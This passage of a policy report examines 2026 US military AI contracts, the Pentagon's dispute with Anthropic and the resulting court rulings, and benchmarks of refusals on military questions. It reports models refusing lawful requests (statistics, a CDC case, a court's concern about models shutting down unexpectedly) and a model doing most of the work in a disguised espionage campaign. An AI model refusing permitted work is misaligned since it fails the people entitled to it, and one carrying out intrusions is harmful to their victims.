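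The department may not know what a contractor has changed in a model. In October 2026 it issued contract templates for asking vendors to document their language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relies on reporting by DefenseScoop, quotes the department conceding that the available information will vary with the contractor's relationship to the developer. Under the White House rules behind the templates, a reseller may have to disclose any filters, hidden instructions or fine-tuning it has added. But those rules are meant to keep models politically neutral, and they do not apply to national security systems.

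An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. These engineers may learn more about how officers use the model than anyone could from logs. But their job under the contract is to help the military use the system, so they are awkwardly placed to inspect it. Secrecy rules would also stop them from describing a suspicious use to colleagues who lack clearance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to Tillipman.

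The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which might include one.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. News reports disagree about the number of companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and treated Google separately because its deal had become public earlier that week. The department's first press release named all seven. Oracle joined a few hours later, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*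 now lists eight. xAI is listed as SpaceX, which had absorbed it.

Some of the eight companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, distinguished between suppliers of proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released any model.

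Michael called the use of open-source suppliers a new effort for the department and said it was meant to avoid dependence on a single supplier after the dispute with Anthropic. It also gives the department much more control, because when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it holds the weights, keeps the logs and decides on every update. The developer may never learn what the model is doing.

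Warren complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She requested the full text of all eight and asked whether their terms were the same. The public can compare only fragments, most of them from OpenAI.

### What "any lawful use" gives away

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. According to Tillipman, he also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request limits a lawful application. The General Services Administration later proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies.

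Under such a clause, the government normally decides at the moment of use what is lawful. A court may disagree, but only if someone finds out about the use and is entitled to sue, and by then the operation is probably over. The department can reasonably defend this arrangement, since every other supplier lets the state interpret the laws of war.

OpenAI accepted the clause and also announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording it published on 28 February begins by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The sentences that follow determine whether the red lines restrict the department any further than the law does.

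### The limit on autonomous weapons

The published contract bars the department from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban does not apply where none of these requires human control. Warren wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's own policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate.

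The department can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, wrote that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not achieve this. Their reasoning runs as follows:

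1. A contract that permits "lawful purposes" normally refers to the law at the time someone acts on the contract. In 1911, for instance, the Supreme Court released a railway from its promise of free lifetime passes because Congress had since banned them.
2. Lawyers who want to fix the law at the date of signing use a special "freezing clause", and OpenAI has published no such clause.
3. The contract mentions the January 2023 version of the directive only to describe what it requires, and the department does not promise to keep following that version.
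4. So if the law or the directive becomes looser, the limit becomes looser too.

The argument is persuasive about the text OpenAI has published. Tillipman is a little more cautious, writing in Washington Technology that the dated reference gives OpenAI's reading limited support and that only the full contract could confirm it.

Howard and Versweyveld also doubt that a freezing clause would bind the government even if OpenAI had one. The cases they cite support this point less well. The railway case was about a promise that a later law had made illegal. If Congress only allowed more uses of autonomous weapons, a department that kept to the old standard would break no law, and its promise would not stop Congress from legislating. Customers routinely accept licences that permit less than the law does. The department could have made such a promise, but nothing published shows that it did.

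OpenAI's more practical protection is keeping its models off edge devices. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after jamming cuts its radio link, and it would stay true if the law changed. The argument is weaker for a weapon that stays connected, or for software on a server that chooses targets and passes them to simpler machines. OpenAI could probably detect a request that openly steers a weapon, but a request to sort images might look the same whether the result goes to an analyst or a launcher.

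### The limit on domestic surveillance

The February wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", in line with existing surveillance law. Critics immediately noticed that this might not cover the commercially available records that had worried Amodei. After a public backlash, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and OpenAI published new language on 2 March. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

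Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence adds that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. This is an improvement because it names a practice the government regards as lawful and rules out at least some of it.

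Much still depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, yet officials could say they had not set out to track any of them. Laperruque also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching it later. On that reading, an official might search records the department already holds without breaching the main prohibition, although "tracking" and "monitoring" might still cover the search.

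A change in the law could also matter here. The new text opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman notes could either reinforce the ban or make it depend on those laws. She leans towards the second reading, which leaves the interpretation to the government.

A breach that depends on intent is also hard to detect. OpenAI's classifiers might flag an official's search for a named American, but they can't determine his purpose. The log would look much the same whether he honestly believed the search was foreign intelligence or only described it that way.

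The exclusion of intelligence agencies looks easier to enforce. OpenAI says the department affirmed that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) will not use its services without a new agreement. Someone can check whether a user works for the NSA, and a new surveillance law would not change the answer. But Laperruque asks what happens in joint task forces, or when an intelligence agency gets another part of the department to run a search for it. The contract sentences that OpenAI quoted also do not include the exclusion, and the parties can negotiate it away.

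### What OpenAI could do about a breach

Repeating the law in a contract has some value because OpenAI could claim breach of contract if it discovered a forbidden use, whereas it generally could not sue over the privacy rights of strangers. OpenAI says it could also end the agreement, but that would not undo a search or a strike. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. For "other transactions", the parties agree on their own dispute procedure, and OpenAI has not published that part.

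This leaves the safety stack as the only safeguard that could stop a forbidden use before it happens. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over it, while the contract permits all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the published text does not settle whether OpenAI must unblock it. The department's preference is fairly clear from Hegseth's memo and from a contract document calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports both the document and OpenAI's statement that it was a draft the company rejected.

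Google has reportedly agreed to a contract that requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and gives it no veto over lawful operations. Reuters took these terms from a report by The Information that it could not verify. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should" is usually weaker than "shall" and may express a hope more than a duty. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If the report is accurate, Google would have little power to stop a breach even if it detected one.

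### OpenAI's July 2026 principles

In July 2026 OpenAI published a set of principles for national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that they apply to the company's existing agreement with the department. Because they are the company's own rules, OpenAI interprets them and can change them, but Congress can't change them. The department never signed them. If an official wants a use that is lawful but violates the principles, OpenAI can refuse only if its contract allows it to.

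The principles also permit more than the red lines suggest. The February summary was that nobody could use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The July text rules out systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but OpenAI explains that a human need not approve each action as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use. A weapon that picks individual targets within those bounds is still an autonomous weapon, and the principles might allow it. They also do not exclude targeting or offensive operations, but call for extra scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process. In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reported the simpler version,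 that the company bars the military from directing autonomous weapons with its technology.

On surveillance, the July text rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to infer sensitive traits and then disadvantage people because of them, even if a new statute allowed it. But its general ban covers only monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a large programme that Congress had authorised with some constraints might be allowed.

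OpenAI concedes in the same document that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". This is in tension with its February claim that it could independently verify compliance. The company says government overseers should check compliance, with help from audit logs and automated tools where the risk is high. This division of labour is sensible if the overseers have access and staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes an initiative the company started in August to train overseers. The company also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which could bind every supplier and the department itself.

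### States that need no permission

These limits work only when a state has to ask the developer for access, which it doesn't for open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT. They meant it to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta called this use unauthorised but had no way to stop it. The researchers' paper showed that they had built the tool but did not show that soldiers had used it.

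China's armed forces have since had good domestic models available. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices mentioned them. Reuters also described a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had promoted as running on DeepSeek. The notices show what the army wants and the publicity shows what Norinco claims, but neither is evidence of how well the systems work in the field. They do show that the Chinese army would still have language models if an American developer refused to supply it. Such a refusal can at most deny it the best closed models, which matters only while those remain clearly ahead.

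A state can also use a closed model by opening accounts like any other customer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators had disguised their purpose. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

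Anthropic found the campaign because the traffic ran through its own servers. It could investigate the accounts, close them and warn the victims, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

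## What a government can do when a developer sets limits

Anthropic could shut out the hackers it found in 2025 by closing their accounts. A developer has much less power over its own government, which writes the procurement rules, can warn other customers away and may be able to order a company to supply it. In 2026 the United States used or threatened several of these measures against Anthropic. Two courts then reviewed the dispute and reached opposite results.

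### From the Venezuela raid to the ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

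The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because Amodei thought surveillance law was out of date and that models were too unreliable for such weapons. He and Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March.

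In February 2026 Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the US raid in Venezuela the month before. Michael probably had this raid in mind when he complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Judge Lin named neither the operation nor the executive, and she found nothing to show whether the executive doubted the operation's legality or only Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to this use, but Michael still cited the remark in his case for treating the company as a danger.

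On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from certain government systems. He might instead use the 1950 Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February.

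At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of Defense, six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would stop military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

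Agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they stayed in place.

Michael set out the formal reasons afterwards in a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two laws on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

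### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the law now known as 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalised computer industry left military networks open to attack. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* traces much of the disagreement between the courts to small differences in wording between the laws' similar definitions.

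| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Who reviewed the designation | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
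| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. In her view, a company does not become a potential enemy of the United States by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

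Michael's memo had described a more alarming danger, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted this. Once the department or a contractor has installed Claude on a military system, the model is static, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing it. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim.

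Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits. Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but the company could not see the scores or the requests. Only the contract held the department to the two limits, and officials could probably have broken them without Anthropic finding out. Their insistence on removing the limits makes sense if they expected to honour whatever they signed, or if they objected in principle to a supplier setting such terms.

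### Whether the government retaliated

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company claiming this has to show that it spoke on a protected matter, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

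Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

Government lawyers replied that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without publicity. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when he rejected their terms. This is reasonable, because the refusal and the publicity came so close together that it is hard to say which provoked the punishment. Lin answered that the two limits had been in force for two years without alarming anyone. She also thought Michael's email of 4 March made little sense if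 he really feared sabotage.

Another of her arguments seems less convincing. She found it inconsistent that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, only days before calling the company a threat. But a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and an army has most reason to worry about one that is both. That still doesn't justify the designation under § 3252, because that law concerns sabotage by an adversary, not dependence on a difficult vendor.

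The breadth of the measures made them harder for the government to defend. A fear that Anthropic might tamper with military software doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and struck most of them down in August. She ruled that the government had also violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to reply before it acted. She rejected a separate claim that the president's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

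### The D.C. Circuit's answer

In the Washington case, three judges refused in April 2026 to suspend the designation under § 4713 while they reviewed it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the possible financial loss to one company against the danger of judges managing the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict". In September the same panel upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition.

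Katsas read § 4713 as covering loyal American suppliers because it refers to "any person". He also held that "manipulate" need not imply bad intent. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to decline certain tasks, whatever its reasons.

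The military argument behind this is stronger than Michael's claim about a remote off switch. A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so without anyone at the company intervening. It might refuse an officer's lawful request in combat, when there is no time to get another model. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

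Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also cited past refusals, which Anthropic had since fixed. Lin describes a case from 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention while the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Michael was also worried because, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin regarded this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as a veto.

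Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

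Even so, the majority's reading is very broad, because most developers train their models to refuse something and every software company decides how its product works. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The majority can reply that § 4713 does not exclude a supplier automatically. Hegseth also had to find that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

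These conditions would offer more protection if the court had enforced them strictly. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority excused procedural failings because hearing the company out would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning gives a supplier the least protection when an official has already made up his mind. Simply cancelling the contract also looks like a less intrusive measure, especially when the supplier has offered to help with the transition. The department argued in the California case that cancelling its own contracts would not remove Claude from its contractors' products.

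The wording of the two laws explains why a designation could fail under § 3252 and survive under § 4713, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin thought the government had acted because Anthropic criticised it in public. The Washington panel, however, had already described the company's refusal as the "impetus" in its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which both look more like punishment than a decision about what the military should buy.

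Anthropic needed to win both cases because either law alone is enough to keep Claude out of defence work. Contractors that use Claude for that work still risk breaking their contracts, despite the ruling in California.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, filed a brief in support. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he signed the finding meant to justify it. "Conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext," they wrote, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

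On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are some evidence, but we can't infer much from them without knowing how many similar petitions failed.

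A victory for Anthropic might also leave the dispute unresolved. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic had to file a second petition against that decision. The court joined the two cases. If a full court faulted only the procedure, the department could presumably give Anthropic proper notice and designate it again.

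### Contracts, compulsion and seizure

A government that dislikes a developer's terms can buy elsewhere. Nobody in the litigation disputed this, and under Lin's ruling the department can still change suppliers by lawful means, MeriTalk reports. But the First Amendment protects contractors too. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether an agency could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. She thought the law was already settled against the government.

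A government that buys elsewhere also gives up the developer's product. In April 2026, weeks after the designations, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Senior White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together. A developer whose model is clearly better than its rivals' keeps some bargaining power even after a ban.

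The Defense Production Act would let the government compel a company instead of replacing it, because the president can use the act to make companies put defence orders ahead of their other work. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not, and it is unclear how much it lets the government demand. An order to deliver the existing Claude before serving other customers would resemble the act's usual applications. An order to supply Claude without usage limits, or to retrain it to refuse less, would require something the company does not sell, and a court might not allow it. The threat could still make a company comply if it can't afford years of litigation.

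A state could also build its own models. If it started from scratch, it would have to compete with AI laboratories for researchers and computer chips, and would probably wait years for a comparable model. It is much cheaper to further train an open-weight model, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama. The result may be less capable than the best closed models, but many military tasks don't require the most capable model.

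Taking control of a laboratory would be the most drastic course. In the United States the president probably couldn't do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without Congress. Congress could authorise the seizure of AI laboratories, but the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. The state would get the model weights and data centres, but the researchers could leave, and it might then struggle to train the next model.

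A government may not need any of these powers for a model already running on a classified network. It could keep the copy and ignore the limits. This would work for a while, but a static copy falls behind newer models, so a state that wants the next version still has to reach some agreement with a developer.

### How much harm a refusal avoids

The department replaced Claude little more than half a year after Trump's order. Officials said that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to rivals by 10 September 2026, and the department also said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The officials who gave the 90 percent figure had an interest in showing that they could manage without the company, but fast replacement is believable because eight other companies had signed agreements for classified networks by May.

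A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer refuses to supply a model for some harmful use. Let H be the harm that use would cause each year, T the number of years under consideration, s the chance that another supplier steps in, and d the delay in years before it does. If nobody steps in, the refusal avoids all the harm, HT. If somebody does, it avoids only the harm during the delay, Hd. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

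harm avoided = H[(1 − s)T + sd]

If the developer has a 95 percent chance of being replaced, and replacement takes half a year, then over five years its refusal avoids H × (0.25 + 0.475), or 0.725H. The total would otherwise have been 5H, so the refusal prevents 14.5 percent of the harm. These values are illustrative, though the delay roughly matches the Pentagon's transition.

That gain disappears if the replacement does about 17 percent more harm each year than the refused model would have, because it makes more mistakes or refuses fewer abusive requests. The replacement is in use for s(T − d) years on average, which is 4.275 here. If it causes a fraction x more harm each year, the extra harm is 4.275xH. When x is about 0.17, this equals the 0.725H that the refusal avoided.

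Other values give very different results:

| Chance of replacement | Delay | Harm avoided over five years | Extra harm from the replacement that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 years | 6.9% | 7% |
| 95% | 0.5 years | 14.5% | 17% |
| 95% | 2 years | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.5 years | 55% | 122% |

The Pentagon's delay may have been shorter than half a year. The department kept using Claude during the phase-out, and OpenAI's contract amendment has the same date as Trump's order, so the military may never have gone without a model for ordinary work. For the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, the relevant delay is the time until a rival could supply them. Nobody outside the department knows how long that was, or whether officials wanted those uses. If that delay was about five weeks, the refusal avoided roughly 7 percent of the harm.

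The more suppliers there are, the more likely a government is to find a replacement for a developer that refuses. If three rivals each have an independent 63 percent chance of agreeing to supply it, the chance that at least one agrees is about 95 percent. A developer acting alone therefore achieves little by withholding a model that others can match. A joint refusal could achieve much more, but nearly every capable supplier would have to take part, and open-weight models would remain available.

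The formula also includes only harm. If the same software would have helped a country defend itself or spared civilians, the refusal delays those benefits too. This omission matters less for Anthropic, which refused only two uses, than for a company that refuses all military work.

### Effects outside the formula

The calculation treats the rival's terms as fixed, but a public refusal can change them. OpenAI announced its own red lines when it took on the Pentagon's work, and it rewrote its surveillance clause within days, after a public backlash. The backlash might have been much smaller if Anthropic had not just made domestic surveillance a national issue. If the new wording made the replacement 10 percent less harmful than the model Anthropic withheld, the total harm avoided in the main example would rise from 14.5 to 23 percent. A modest effect on a competitor's contract could therefore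 prevent almost as much harm as the half-year delay. It is unknown whether OpenAI's wording has had any such effect, because much depends on how the department interprets it.

Punishing one developer for its limits can also discourage others from setting their own. Other developers watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, and some may have decided that strict terms were not worth the risk. The 17 former officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain-risk designation". In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about how people might misuse the technology. Google reportedly signed a contract that obliges it to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. It may have accepted those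 terms because it feared similar treatment, or for commercial reasons alone.

The dispute did make the subject public. It produced a court record of how Claude Gov works and what officials and the company said to each other, which neither side would otherwise have published. Voters and legislators can now argue about particular contract terms. The formula does not include this benefit, which would be hard to value because it depends on whether Congress or anyone else acts on what it has learned.

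Legal precedent may matter most in the long run, and so far it is mixed. Lin's ruling makes it riskier for officials to punish a supplier for speaking out, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier for them to exclude a supplier under § 4713 for how it trains its models. If that ruling stands, the next developer to negotiate with the Pentagon will know that its model's refusals can be grounds for exclusion, even if the developer keeps its objections private.

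## How models are changed and tested for military use

The D.C. Circuit took seriously the danger that a model might refuse an officer's lawful request at a bad moment. Commercial models do refuse some military work, because developers train them to serve the public and can't tell who is asking. A question about where an ambush is likeliest along a road may come from a convoy planner or from someone planning the ambush. Refusing such questions does little harm in civilian life, where few people have a good reason to ask them. But intelligence analysts need summaries of intercepted conversations about killing, and staff officers need to know how an enemy might attack. According to The Intercept, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, a refusal most of the public would probably approve of but one that makes the model useless to a targeting officer.

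### How often models refuse military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and so has an interest in showing that civilian ones fall short. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI help, aiming for ones that soldiers often ask but that a model would probably refuse.

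Software searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". When it found one, a separate language model classified the answer as a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. Two other models classified the same answers and matched its classifications about 99 percent of the time. The table shows the results, in percent, for some of the models tested.

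| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 96.7 | 0 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2 percent. The blank answers probably came from separate filters rather than from the models. One version of Grok refused 42 percent of the questions when it answered directly and 83 percent when it reasoned first, so a model's refusal rate depends partly on how people run it. The public models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

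The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates, including GPT 5.2's 95 percent, do not apply to an army's requests as a whole. If 2 percent of a unit's questions resembled theirs, a model that refused 95 percent of those would refuse about 2 percent of all the unit's questions.

For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 519 multiple-choice questions from the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, rules of engagement and ethics regulation, then checked the questions by hand. None of the 21 models they tested refused more than 1.7 percent. Some models took both this test and the veterans' test, so the difference in refusal rates must come mainly from the questions. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions but only 1.3 percent of those in *ARMOR 2025*, and GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7 percent of the veterans' questions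 but none in *ARMOR 2025*. Johns and colleagues asked models only to pick the correct rule from three options, and they had screened the questions to avoid violence. Even so, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have set off a few refusals. They argue that rare refusals still matter because they tend to come in serious situations, such as when someone asks whether troops may open fire.

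Neither test includes requests that a model ought to refuse, so a model that would help with anything, including a massacre, could get a perfect score for compliance. The teams also didn't measure how often a model refuses unlawful orders while still answering lawful questions, which would help in judging the risk of malevolent use. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models with "zero refusals". They also want to keep any safety behaviour that doesn't stop soldiers from carrying out a mission, so there would be no protection when the mission itself is a crime.

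### The government versions

In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic advertises that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at interpreting intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security. Stopping a model from rejecting documents because they are marked classified is reasonable and need not make the model more willing to help with crimes. Anthropic also claims that Claude Gov went through the same safety tests as its other models, but the announcement gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't judge how narrow the change is.

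OpenAI's first version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil may have differed from the public one mainly in where it ran. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced "a custom ChatGPT" in February, but Albergotti reported that it would keep the usual restrictions. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), the version now on the portal, ChatGPT Mil, is meant for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the portal's models for combat.

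Planning can be closely tied to combat, however. Before GenAI.mil offered ChatGPT, nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The department told Congress that this usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The same skills would help a staff write orders for a real operation, although the portal is not cleared for the secret information such orders normally contain.

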